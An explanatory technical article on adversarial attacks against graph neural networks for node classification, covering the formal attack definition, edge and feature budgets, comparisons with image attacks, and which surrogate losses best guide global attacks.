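# Adversarial attacks on node classification in attributed graphs: the formal definition and its budgets on edges and features

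## Node classification on a graph with features

Many data sets record things and the relations between them, such as papers and their citations or bank accounts and the payments between them. Node classification means predicting a category for each thing, or node, in such a network, for instance a paper's topic or whether an account belongs to a fraudster. An adversarial attack on node classification is a deliberate, limited change to the network that makes a model predict the wrong category. The attacker may add or delete links or alter the nodes' descriptions, either after the model is trained (evasion) or before (poisoning). *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on networks whose nodes carry descriptions. One of its motivating examples is a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change a model's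 prediction for another account.

How vulnerable a model looks depends heavily on which changes the attacker may make. Stating those limits exactly requires notation for the graph, a model that makes the predictions, and a measure of the model's confidence in each prediction.

### The matrices A and X

One example is Cora, a citation network used throughout this literature. The version in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) has 2,708 research papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper's class is one of seven research topics.

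The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column for each paper, and the entry A_uv is 1 if papers u and v share a link and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of citations, so A is symmetric and each edge appears in it twice, as A_uv and A_vu. The feature matrix X records the papers' descriptions, with one row per paper and one column for each of 1,433 words. An entry of 1 means that the word occurs in the paper. Together the matrices form an attributed graph, G = (A, X).

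Both matrices consist mostly of zeros. In Cora, only 5,429 of the 3,665,278 possible pairs of papers are linked, or about one in 675, and the average paper has four neighbours. An attacker can therefore choose from 5,429 edges to delete and more than 3.6 million to add.

The entries of X need not be zeros and ones. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) describes the older practice of counting or weighting words and a newer one in which a language model encodes each node's text as a vector of real numbers. With the newer method, X keeps the same shape, but an entry no longer represents a word that someone could add or delete.

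Some attack studies, including the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, use Cora-ML, a related data set with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. Its average degree (number of links per node) is 5.68, so results on one data set do not carry over exactly to the other.

### Labels for a few nodes, predictions for the rest

In node classification, the model gets the correct class, or label, of each node in a set V_L and has to predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes V_U. Kipf and Welling gave their model 20 labels per class on Cora, 140 in all, which is about 5% of the papers. The task is semi-supervised because training also uses the words and links of the unlabelled papers, which are in X and A.

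In the same experiments, a plain neural network that used only each paper's words reached 55.1% accuracy on Cora, while the version that also used the citations reached 81.5%. The usual explanation is homophily, the tendency of neighbouring nodes to share a class. Papers on neural networks mostly cite other papers on neural networks, so a paper's neighbours are good evidence about its topic even when its own words are ambiguous. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes the opposite case in fraud networks, where fraudulent accounts link to legitimate ones for cover and averaging over neighbours removes the signal that would identify them. Adding those links is in effect an attack on the edges.

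Studies differ in how many labels they provide. Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes and used half of those to decide when to stop training. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) trained on 10% of the nodes, tuned on another 10% and tested on the remaining 80%.

Studies also differ in whether learning is transductive or inductive, which matters more for robustness. In transductive learning, the test nodes are already part of the graph during training. On Cora, for example, the model sees all 2,708 papers and only has to predict the missing labels. In inductive learning, the model must classify nodes that were absent during training. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced a model designed for cases like Reddit, where new posts arrive constantly and retraining for each one is undesirable.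 Bahi regards the inductive setting as the one that matters for deployed systems, which keep encountering new users and new molecules.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that in the transductive setting a model can count as perfectly robust although it has learned nothing that would help it classify a new node. If the attacker changes the graph only after training, the defender has already seen the clean graph, including the test nodes. The model can therefore store a copy of that graph and predict from it, ignoring the graph it is given later. Its predictions never change, so it loses no accuracy under attack. This does not work in the inductive setting, because the stored copy does not contain the nodes that the model has to classify.

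Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible network on deliberately altered versions of Cora, using labels for the test nodes that had been guessed from the clean graph. The network's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attack. They attribute this to memorisation, since the network could learn which guessed label went with each paper's features and ignore the links.

### The graph convolutional network

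A graph neural network (GNN) computes a prediction for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the standard example, and most attacks on node classification took it as their first victim. With two layers it reads

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ ), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) and Ã = A + I.

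The matrix I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding it to A gives every node a link to itself, so that a paper's own words count along with those of its neighbours. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for node v is the number of links of v plus one, the extra one being the new link to itself. The two factors D̃^(−1/2) then scale each link according to how well connected its two ends are:

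Â_uv = Ã_uv / √(D̃_uu · D̃_vv).

If a paper v has two neighbours, then D̃_vv = 3. A neighbour with four links has D̃_uu = 5, so the link between them has weight 1/√15, or about 0.26. If the neighbour has 99 links instead, the weight falls to 1/√300, or about 0.06. The weight of v's link to itself is 1/3. Adding a link at v brings in a new neighbour and also raises D̃_vv from 3 to 4, which lowers the weight of every link v already has.

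Â is the normalised adjacency matrix. The product ÂX replaces each paper's row of word indicators with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The trainable weight matrix W⁽⁰⁾ compresses the 1,433 word columns into a small number of hidden values, 16 in the Cora experiments. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second multiplication by Â combines each node's hidden values with its neighbours' values, and W⁽¹⁾ turns the 16 hidden values into seven class scores. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total. Z_vc is the predicted probability that node v belongs to class c, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

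Training adjusts the two weight matrices so as to make the loss

L = −Σ ln Z_vy, summed over the nodes v in V_L, with y the known class of v,

as small as possible. Only labelled nodes enter the sum, but the unlabelled ones influence it through Â and X. On Cora the two weight matrices hold 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 = 23,040 numbers, and their size does not depend on the number of nodes or edges. Anyone can therefore run the trained weights on an altered graph G′ = (A′, X′), which is what an attack after training relies on.

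The formula makes each prediction depend on nodes up to two links away. Row v of Â has non-zero entries only for v and its direct neighbours, so after the first layer the hidden values of v contain information from exactly those nodes. The second layer mixes in the hidden values of each neighbour u, which contain information from the words of u's own neighbours. In a network with K layers, a prediction depends on nodes up to K links away.

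Only features within two links of v affect its prediction, but links slightly further out also matter. If w is two links from v, the weight of the link from w to the node between them depends on how many links w has, so a new link from w to a distant node also changes the result at v, though usually by little. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for a paper without modifying the paper itself.

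### The classification margin

A prediction is either right or wrong, which is too coarse for an attacker who wants to know which change brings the model closest to an error. The classification margin supplies a finer scale. For a node v with true class y it is

M_v = Z_vy − max Z_vc, with the maximum over all classes c other than y.

If the model gives a paper the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first class is the true one, the margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If an attack changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the margin becomes −0.1. A negative margin means that the model misclassifies the node. This can happen on the clean graph too, because no model classifies every node correctly. Zügner and colleagues plot this margin in their results, but their attack uses the difference of log-probabilities, which is ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 ≈ 0.69 in the first example. The two versions always have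 the same sign, but their sizes are not comparable.

Ngo and colleagues treat a small margin as a sign that a node is easy to attack. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but degree matters too, because nodes with many neighbours tend to resist attacks. Most earlier studies attack 40 nodes that the model classifies correctly: the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest and 20 picked at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this sample may contain too few high-degree nodes and so inflate the reported success of attacks.

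### A toy graph

A very small example shows the same mechanics without any matrices. Let every node carry a single number, its score, so that X has just one column. The target node v has the score +0.2 and two neighbours with the score +1 each. All other nodes in the graph have the score −1, and none of them has a link to v. The model averages the scores of v and its neighbours and predicts class 1 if the result is positive and class 0 otherwise. On the clean graph it computes

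(0.2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2.2 / 3 = 0.733,

and predicts class 1, which is also the true class of v. If class 0 gets a fixed score of 0, the result 0.733 is at the same time the classification margin of v. Most of it comes from the neighbours. On its own, v would only just fall on the positive side.

The averaging rule simplifies one of the layers used by Hamilton and colleagues, which takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbours and then applies trainable weights. They note that this layer differs from the GCN of Kipf and Welling only by a minor normalisation constant. The constant changes the scores but hardly affects the model's behaviour. If the two neighbours of v had no links besides the one to v, the GCN's weights would give 0.2/3 + 2/√6 = 0.883 instead of 0.733. The toy model also has a single layer, so only direct neighbours count, and each of the three scores has a third of the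 weight. With 50 neighbours, each score would have a weight of 1/51. This is the simplest reason why the scores of well-connected nodes are harder to change.

### Adversarial examples for images

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated a picture x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. They looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that makes a classifier f assign a chosen wrong class to x + r, with all pixels still between 0 and 1. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see.

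Euclidean length is one of the ℓp norms. The ℓp norm of r is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values of its entries, each raised to the power p. Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and as p grows the norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed a bound ε on the ℓ∞ norm and looked for the most damaging change within it. In their best-known demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change how a network classified a photograph.

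In its common form, then, the definition starts from a picture x that f classifies correctly. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

and if x′ still shows what x shows. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a panda. Two pictures of it look identical to the human eye, yet the classifier recognises the animal in one of them and gives a wrong answer for the other.

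The attacker searches within the bound for the worst-case change, which can be far more damaging than the average one. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could barely read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Changes roughly a sixteenth of that size, computed against that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

What counts as a small ε depends on the data. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by 0.25, a quarter of the full range, which would grossly distort a photograph. They justified this by noting that such pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. The bound thus stands in for a judgement that a person could make by looking. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that nobody can easily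 make that judgement for a large graph, and it is unclear whether changing a few edges always preserves a node's true class.

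## The full definition, compared with the one for images

One way of writing the attack on images also carries over to graphs almost unchanged. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give each image x a set S of allowed changes, which in their experiments contains every change within an ℓ∞ bound ε. The attacker looks for the change δ in S that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ denotes the model's trained weights and y the true class. On a graph, the attacker also maximizes the loss, but searches through altered graphs.

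### The general problem

Given a clean graph G = (A, X), the attacker wants the altered graph G′ = (A′, X′) that solves

maximise Σ ℓ( f_θ(G′)_v , y_v ), summed over the target nodes v in T, with G′ in Φ(G),

where θ minimises the training loss on either G or G′. Here f_θ(G′)_v is the model's output for node v on the altered graph, y_v is the class of v, and ℓ is a loss that grows as the output moves away from y_v. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, use this form with the sign reversed, so that their attacker minimises. To get a particular attack from it, one has to fix the attacker's goal, the timing, the admissible set and the attacker's knowledge.

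The goal consists of T and ℓ. If T is a single node, the attacker wants one wrong prediction, for example about one bank account. If T contains all unlabelled nodes, the attacker wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. Many papers on graphs call these attacks targeted and untargeted, but in work on images a targeted attack forces a particular wrong class. Günnemann therefore prefers the terms local and global attacks in *Graph Neural Networks*.

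The timing of the attack determines which graph the model trains on. In an evasion attack, the model trains on the clean graph, so θ stays fixed during the search. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on G′, so each candidate graph has its own θ and the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another.

The admissible set Φ(G) determines which graphs count as attacks at all. In principle any measure of distance between graphs could define it. One candidate is the edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other when the matching between their nodes is free. Günnemann notes that computing it is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large graphs. Most studies count changed matrix entries instead:

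‖A′ − A‖₀ + ‖X′ − X‖₀ ≤ Δ,

where ‖·‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries.

The attacker's knowledge does not appear in the formula, but it affects which member of Φ(G) the attacker finds. Jin and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters as well as the graph and the labels. In a gray-box attack the attacker has the training labels but not the parameters, and usually trains a surrogate model on them. In a black-box attack the attacker has neither and can only query the model for outputs. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, use "gray-box" differently, for an attacker who has full access to the model while building a generator of adversarial examples and needs no access afterwards. Günnemann recommends judging a model by white-box attacks, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge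 also withstands one with less.

In the toy graph from the previous section, the target v has the score 0.2, its two neighbours have the score 1, and every other node has the score −1. The model averages v's score with those of its neighbours. Let T = {v}, keep the model fixed, take the negative margin as the loss, and let Φ(G) contain all graphs within Δ edge flips of G. With Δ = 1, the attacker can delete a neighbour, which gives an average of 1.2/2 = 0.6, or link v to a new node, which gives 1.2/4 = 0.3. The new link is the worst case, but the prediction does not change. With Δ = 2, the worst case is 0.04, after two new links. With Δ = 3, it is −0.4, after deleting both neighbours and adding one new link, and the model predicts the wrong class.

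For images, Xu and colleagues also define robustness as the length of the smallest change that fools the model. For v, the smallest such change is three flips. The smallest change and the worst case under a fixed budget are two ways of describing the same robustness, but studies of graphs usually report the worst case.

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) calls a model robust for a node if its prediction there is the same on every graph in the admissible set. One counterexample disproves robustness, but a failed attack does not prove it, since a better search might have succeeded. A model that is robust on one admissible set is also robust on every subset of it, and enlarging the set can make the worst case worse but never better. In the toy graph, the same model is robust for v at Δ = 2 but not at Δ = 3.

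The definition also applies when there is no attacker. Günnemann gives the example of gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges because of how researchers construct them. In such a network, the worst graph in Φ(G) represents the most damaging measurement error.

### Two definitions from 2018

Zügner and colleagues published the first version of this problem, together with Nettack, an algorithm that solves it approximately. In their version, T is a single node, edge flips and feature changes share one budget Δ, and every change must involve a node from a set that the attacker controls. The attacker minimises the log-probability version of the margin, and the model trains on G′. Zügner and colleagues also consider a simpler variant in which the model is fixed.

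In experiments by Zügner and colleagues, a few changes to the graph significantly reduced accuracy. This was far from obvious beforehand. As they point out, the graph might make predictions more robust, because each one depends on several nodes jointly, or less robust, because altering one node affects many others.

Working in parallel, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) defined the problem differently in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Their attacker gets 1 if the model misclassifies the target on the altered graph and 0 otherwise, and the altered graph must be equivalent to the clean one, meaning that the true class stays the same. One of their two tests for equivalence uses a perfect classifier, which exists only in special cases. They created such a case with random graphs whose class was the number of disconnected pieces, which a simple program can count.

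For real data, Dai and colleagues instead require the modifications to be small. Fewer than m edges may change, and every edge in the altered graph must join two nodes that were at most b edges apart in the clean graph. With b = 2, a member of a social network could befriend only friends of friends. Dai and colleagues justify these limits by noting that a sudden burst of new friendships, or a friendship between people with no friend in common, would look suspicious.

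Their definition allows adding edges as well as deleting them, but in the node classification experiments the attacker could only delete a single edge within two links of the target. Trying every such deletion and choosing the most damaging one still lowered the accuracy of a GCN from 81.0% to 70.7% on Cora and from 71.6% to 62.5% on Citeseer, another citation network. Deleting an edge at random lowered it only to 78.5% on Cora. On a network of e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes, the worst deletion lowered accuracy less, from 88.67% to 85.22%.

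Deleting two edges would have reduced accuracy on the citation networks to 60% or lower. Dai and colleagues chose not to report this as an attack because most nodes have few edges, and losing two might change a node's true class. The damage from one deletion is a lower bound on the damage possible from one flip of either kind, since an attacker who can also add edges can still choose any deletion.

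Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, changed the target from one node to all unlabelled nodes and wrote the admissible set as Φ(G). The definition has changed little since. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues uses the same combined budget on edges and features as Nettack. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) limits the fraction of edges flipped rather than the number, ‖A′ − A‖₀ / ‖A‖₀ ≤ Δ, so Δ = 0.05 allows 399 flips on Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges.

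### What differs from images

| | Image classification | Node classification |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixel values, by any small amount | Edges, and often features, that are either 0 or 1 |
| What a prediction depends on | The picture itself | The node and others up to K links away, for K layers |
| Budget | A separate one for each picture | One for all predictions on the same altered graph |
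| Check by eye | Easy | Impractical for a large graph |
| Test inputs during training | Absent | Present in the transductive setting |
| Size of a typical example | 3,072 colour values | 3,946,645 pairs of nodes |

The sizes come from two standard data sets, CIFAR-10 and Cora-ML. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, 2026). With three colour values per pixel, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs of nodes that could have a link.

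The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image, each by up to about 3% of its range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended models that share this budget, which makes them directly comparable. The most robust classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Work on graphs has no equally settled convention, and Ngo and colleagues found that differences in experimental setup can reverse conclusions about which attack is stronger.

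Attacks on images are usually limited in how far they can move each value, but an ℓ∞ bound of this kind doesn't work for edges. Every flip changes an entry of the adjacency matrix by exactly 1, so a bound below 1 forbids all flips and a bound of 1 permits all of them. The budget for attacks on graphs therefore limits how many entries change.

### Why small steps do not work on edges

On images, an attacker can follow the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues move every pixel a small step in that direction, push any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge, and repeat. They ran this from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were all close together. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not find changes that raise the loss much more.

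One can compute the same gradient for a graph by letting edge weights vary between 0 and 1, but the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in weight, which the attacker cannot make. In the toy graph, let a be the weight of a new link from v to a node with the score −1. The output is then (2.2 − a)/(3 + a), and its slope at a = 0 is −0.578. Extrapolating along that slope to a full link gives an output of 0.156, but the true value is 0.3. When a neighbour is deleted, the gradient instead underestimates the drop in output, giving 0.089 when the true drop is 0.133.

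The gradient ranks the two flips correctly in this example, but it can do worse on real graphs. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) shows cases where the gradient predicts that a flip will lower the loss but the flip raises it, and pairs of flips that each lower the loss alone but raise it together. Its attack searches without gradients, by repeatedly combining and randomly changing sets of flips, and reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. Some models had therefore looked more robust than they were, because earlier attacks had stopped searching before they found the worst graph.

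### Neighbours and a shared budget

In an evasion attack on images, the attacker must change a picture to change its prediction. On a graph, the attacker can change the prediction for a node by changing only other nodes. If the scores of v's two neighbours in the toy graph change from 1 to −1, the output becomes (0.2 − 2)/3 = −0.6, and the model misclassifies v although its own score and links are unchanged. Nettack includes this case as an influencer attack.

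Edges determine which nodes contribute to a prediction, so an attacker who adds an edge can also enlarge that set of nodes. Changing pixels in an ordinary image network has no comparable effect. A proof that a prediction is safe therefore has to consider every node that could contribute under some graph in Φ(G), including nodes too far away to contribute in G.

The dependence between nodes also affects how one counts successes. A test on CIFAR-10 gives each image its own budget, and robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. One can count the same way for a local attack on a graph, choosing a different G′ for each target. Dai and colleagues did this on Cora, where accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.7%. The drop means that 103 of the 1,000 test nodes each had some edge deletion that fooled the model, not that deleting one edge causes 103 errors. A global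 attack has to cause all its errors with one altered graph.

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why fooling several nodes in one graph is harder than attacking each separately. Some attacks exclude each other, since fooling one node may require an edge that must be absent to fool another. Even compatible attacks have to share one budget. Suppose three nodes lie far apart and fooling each takes two flips. With Δ = 2, the attacker can fool any one of them, but no more than one in the same graph. Checking the nodes separately would count none of the predictions as robust, although at least two are correct on every admissible graph.

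In symbols, the separate check computes

Σ min 1[ f_v(G′) = f_v(G) ], with a new minimum over G′ for each node v,

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 otherwise. The joint check puts the minimum in front of the sum, so that all nodes share one G′, and its value is never smaller. The difference can be very large. On Citeseer, Schuchardt and colleagues raised the average number of feature changes for which they could prove predictions safe from 7 to 351, without changing the model. They obtained much of this from the fact that a change in one part of the graph does not reach predictions elsewhere. Anyone comparing two robustness figures for graphs thus needs to know whether the attacker had one graph or a new one for every node.

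### Inspection and training data

Mądry and colleagues choose S to capture whether two images look alike, and concede that the ℓ∞ bound does this imperfectly. Nobody can check an altered graph by looking at it. A drawing of Cora-ML would have 7,981 lines between 2,810 points, and one more line would go unnoticed even if it mattered. Zügner and colleagues conclude that a budget alone may not be enough, so they also require the altered graph to meet statistical conditions.

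In the transductive setting, the test nodes are already present during training, which matters for the timing of the attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 separate test images, so it is natural to imagine a finished model that receives an altered picture. The transductive setting has no later batch of test data, so Zügner and colleagues consider the usual evasion attack unrealistic there and retrain the model on the altered graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues keep the evasion attack but train on a part of the graph that excludes the test nodes, so that a model cannot appear robust merely by memorising the clean graph.

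### How many altered graphs there are

Cora-ML has 3,946,645 pairs of nodes, so 3,946,645 graphs differ from it by one edge flip. About 7.8 × 10¹² graphs (3,946,645 × 3,946,644 / 2) differ from it by two. A computer that evaluated a million graphs per second would need four seconds for the graphs one flip away, 90 days for those two flips away and around 325,000 years for those three flips away. With a budget of 399 flips, 5% of the edges, the number of graphs has 1,766 digits.

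Papers give slightly different formulas for this number. Zügner and Günnemann count the ways of choosing Δ entries from the N² entries of the adjacency matrix, which treats A_uv and A_vu as separate choices and grows like N^(2Δ). Akhondzadeh and colleagues raise the number of node pairs to the power of the budget, which counts the same set of flips once for each order. Both overstate the exact count, but either way there are too many graphs to try them all.

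Dai and colleagues saw some hope for defenders because a fixed set of nodes has a finite number of possible graphs, so the altered graphs could be added to the training data. But 2,810 nodes have 2^3,946,645 possible graphs, too many for this to help much in practice. They instead tried deleting random edges during training, which takes little computation, and this reduced the attacks' success rate by about one percentage point.

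Images also have a huge number of possible altered versions, so the number alone doesn't make graphs harder to attack. With colour values in the usual 256 steps, each value in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings within the budget of 8/255, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of the image. The attacker can ignore nearly all of them because the gradient is a reliable guide.

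On a graph, restricting where the flips may occur helps more. Only 2,809 flips directly involve a given target node, and they form 3,943,836 pairs, so an attacker limited to these flips can try every pair.

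## What the attacker maximises: one node or many

A local (or targeted) attack uses its whole budget to get one node misclassified. In a global attack, many nodes share the budget, and a flip that helps misclassify one of them usually doesn't help with the others. The admissible set Φ(G) can be the same in both cases, but the attacker maximises a different quantity, and a poor choice of that quantity can hide half of the damage that a budget allows.

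### One target node

In Nettack, the attacker looks for the altered graph that solves

maximise max ( ln Z′_vc − ln Z′_v,old ), with the inner maximum over all classes c other than c_old and G′ in Φ(G).

Z′ holds the model's probabilities on the altered graph, and c_old is the class of the target v on the clean graph. The expression is the negative of the log-probability margin. It is negative while the model predicts c_old and becomes positive once another class has a higher probability. The attacker does not choose the wrong class in advance, so the model may end up predicting any of the other classes.

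Taking logarithms also simplifies the calculation. Softmax divides every exponentiated score in a row by the same total, and in a difference of logarithms this total cancels:

ln Z_vc − ln Z_v,old = z_vc − z_v,old,

where z_vc is the score of class c before softmax. Zügner and colleagues also drop the ReLU from the two-layer GCN, which lets them merge its two weight matrices into one matrix W. In this surrogate model, the scores are the entries of Â²XW, and the objective is the difference between two entries in the row of v.

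Many other attacks maximise the cross-entropy −ln Z_vy, the same loss that training minimises. This is often good enough for a single node, but with three or more classes it can disagree with Nettack's objective. Suppose the attacker can produce two graphs, on which the model gives v the class probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.40, 0.59, 0.01), with the true class listed first. Cross-entropy is higher on the first graph (1.08 against 0.92), although the model still classifies v correctly there. Nettack's objective is higher on the second (0.39 against −0.03), where the model misclassifies v.

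Zügner and colleagues let c_old be either the class that the model predicts on the clean graph or the true class. The choice matters only when the clean prediction is wrong. For example, if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and a wrong class 0.6, the objective with the true class as c_old starts at +0.69, and the attacker has succeeded without changing anything. With the predicted class as c_old, it starts at −0.69, and the easiest way to raise it may be to lift the true class above the wrong one, which would count as a successful attack even though it corrects the model's error.

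Zügner and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph. It returns when the attacker doesn't know the true classes, as is normal for unlabelled nodes. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the surrogate model's predictions on the clean graph as pseudo-labels. If the surrogate is right about 81.5% of the nodes, as Kipf and Welling's GCN was on Cora, nearly one pseudo-label in five is wrong, and flips aimed at those nodes either don't help the attacker or help the model.

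The choice also affects what a robustness figure means. Robustness measured against the predicted class shows only whether the attack changes the model's predictions, so a model can score perfectly even if those predictions are wrong.

### Many nodes and one budget

A global attacker wants as many errors as possible:

maximise Σ 1[ f_v(G′) ≠ y_v ], summed over the nodes v in T, with ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ Δ.

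This count of errors changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide a search. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. This is different from a surrogate model, which replaces the victim model. Most early global attacks used the average cross-entropy as this loss.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found that on large graphs the cross-entropy often rose during an attack while accuracy did not change. In some runs, accuracy fell and then recovered almost to its clean value while the loss kept rising. This happens because −ln Z_vy grows without limit as Z_vy approaches zero. An attacker can therefore keep raising the average loss by lowering Z_vy for nodes that are already misclassified, which adds no errors. This does little harm with images, because each image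 has its own budget.

Liu and colleagues show the same effect through the chain rule. The derivative of ln P is 1/P, so if the model gives a node's labelled class probability P, that node has weight 1/P in the gradient. A node at 0.1 has weight 10 and a node at 0.4 has weight 2.5. Every flip that lowers a node's probability raises its weight, so the next flip is more likely to go to the same node. In their two-class example, after one deletion, one node is at 0.2, already misclassified, and another is at 0.6. The sensible next step is to attack the node at 0.6, but following the gradient means attacking the one at 0.2 again.

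An alternative is the Carlini-Wagner loss, which attacks on graphs took over from work on images. Let m_v = z_vy − max z_vc be the gap in scores between the true class and the best wrong class, which always has the same sign as the classification margin M_v. For a single node, the losses are then

- cross-entropy: −ln Z_vy
- Carlini-Wagner: min( −m_v , 0 )
- tanh margin: tanh( −m_v ).

The Carlini-Wagner loss is zero for every node that the model gets wrong, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing such a node further. Geisler and colleagues proposed the tanh margin, which uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that is steep around zero and levels off towards −1 and 1.

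### Three nodes and one flip

Suppose a model classifies three nodes, A, B and C, into two classes. Their margins are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.8, so the model is already wrong about C. The probabilities of the true class are 0.55, 0.95 and 0.10, and the gaps in scores are 0.20, 2.94 and −2.20. If the attacker has one flip left, which can lower the score gap of any one node by 0.5, it produces a second error only if the attacker uses it on A.

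| Loss | Rise if the flip goes to A | to B | to C | Best choice under this loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.256 | 0.032 | 0.460 | C |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.201 | 0.500 | 0 | B |
| Tanh margin | 0.489 | 0.009 | 0.015 | A |

Only the tanh margin leads the attacker to A, the node whose prediction the flip can change. With cross-entropy, the attacker uses the flip on a node that is already misclassified. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the attacker chooses B, whose gap falls from 2.94 to 2.44 and whose prediction stays correct. The attacker prefers B because A's loss can rise by at most 0.201, since it stops at zero once A is misclassified. An attacker who uses only gradients does slightly better with this loss, because its slope is the same for both nodes and the attacker is as likely to choose A as B.

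Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the logarithm and lowering the sum of the probabilities Z_vy. With this loss, the attacker in the example also uses the flip on A, where the probability falls by 0.124, against 0.030 for B and 0.037 for C. They say their loss gives every node equal importance. That is true of changes in probability, but as a function of the scores, the loss is steepest near the boundary between the classes. With two classes, it is the tanh margin on a different scale, because the true class has probability σ(m_v), where σ is the logistic function, and tanh(−m) = 1 − 2σ(2m).

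### When a loss leads to the largest number of errors

Geisler and colleagues state two properties that a loss ℓ for global attacks should have. It should give no reason to attack a node that is already wrong:

∂ℓ/∂z_vy = 0 whenever M_v < 0.

And among the nodes that are still right, it should be steeper for those closer to the boundary:

∂ℓ/∂z_vy at margin M₀ < ∂ℓ/∂z_vy at margin M₁, whenever 0 < M₀ < M₁.

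Raising the score of the true class lowers the attacker's loss, so these derivatives are negative, and a more negative one means a steeper slope. The cross-entropy derivatives for A, B and C are −0.45, −0.05 and −0.90. Ranking by steepness correctly places A before B, but it also places C ahead of both. The Carlini-Wagner derivatives are −1, −1 and 0, so C contributes nothing to the gradient, but A and B are tied.

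A loss with both properties gives the largest possible number of errors if two simplifying assumptions hold. First, no part of the graph affects the predictions for more than one attacked node. Second, the number of flips needed to fool a node depends only on the size of its margin and grows with it, Δ_v = g(|M_v|). The attacker then works through the nodes from the steepest loss to the flattest, making the flips needed to fool each one, until the budget runs out.

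The proof is an exchange argument. Under the assumptions, ordering the nodes by increasing margin also orders them by the number of flips needed to misclassify them. If a plan included a node with a larger margin and left out one with a smaller margin, the attacker could swap them without using more flips or losing an error. Therefore, no plan causes more errors than taking the nodes that need the fewest flips first. If four nodes need 1, 2, 2 and 5 flips and Δ = 5, this plan causes three errors, while a plan that includes the last node causes only one.

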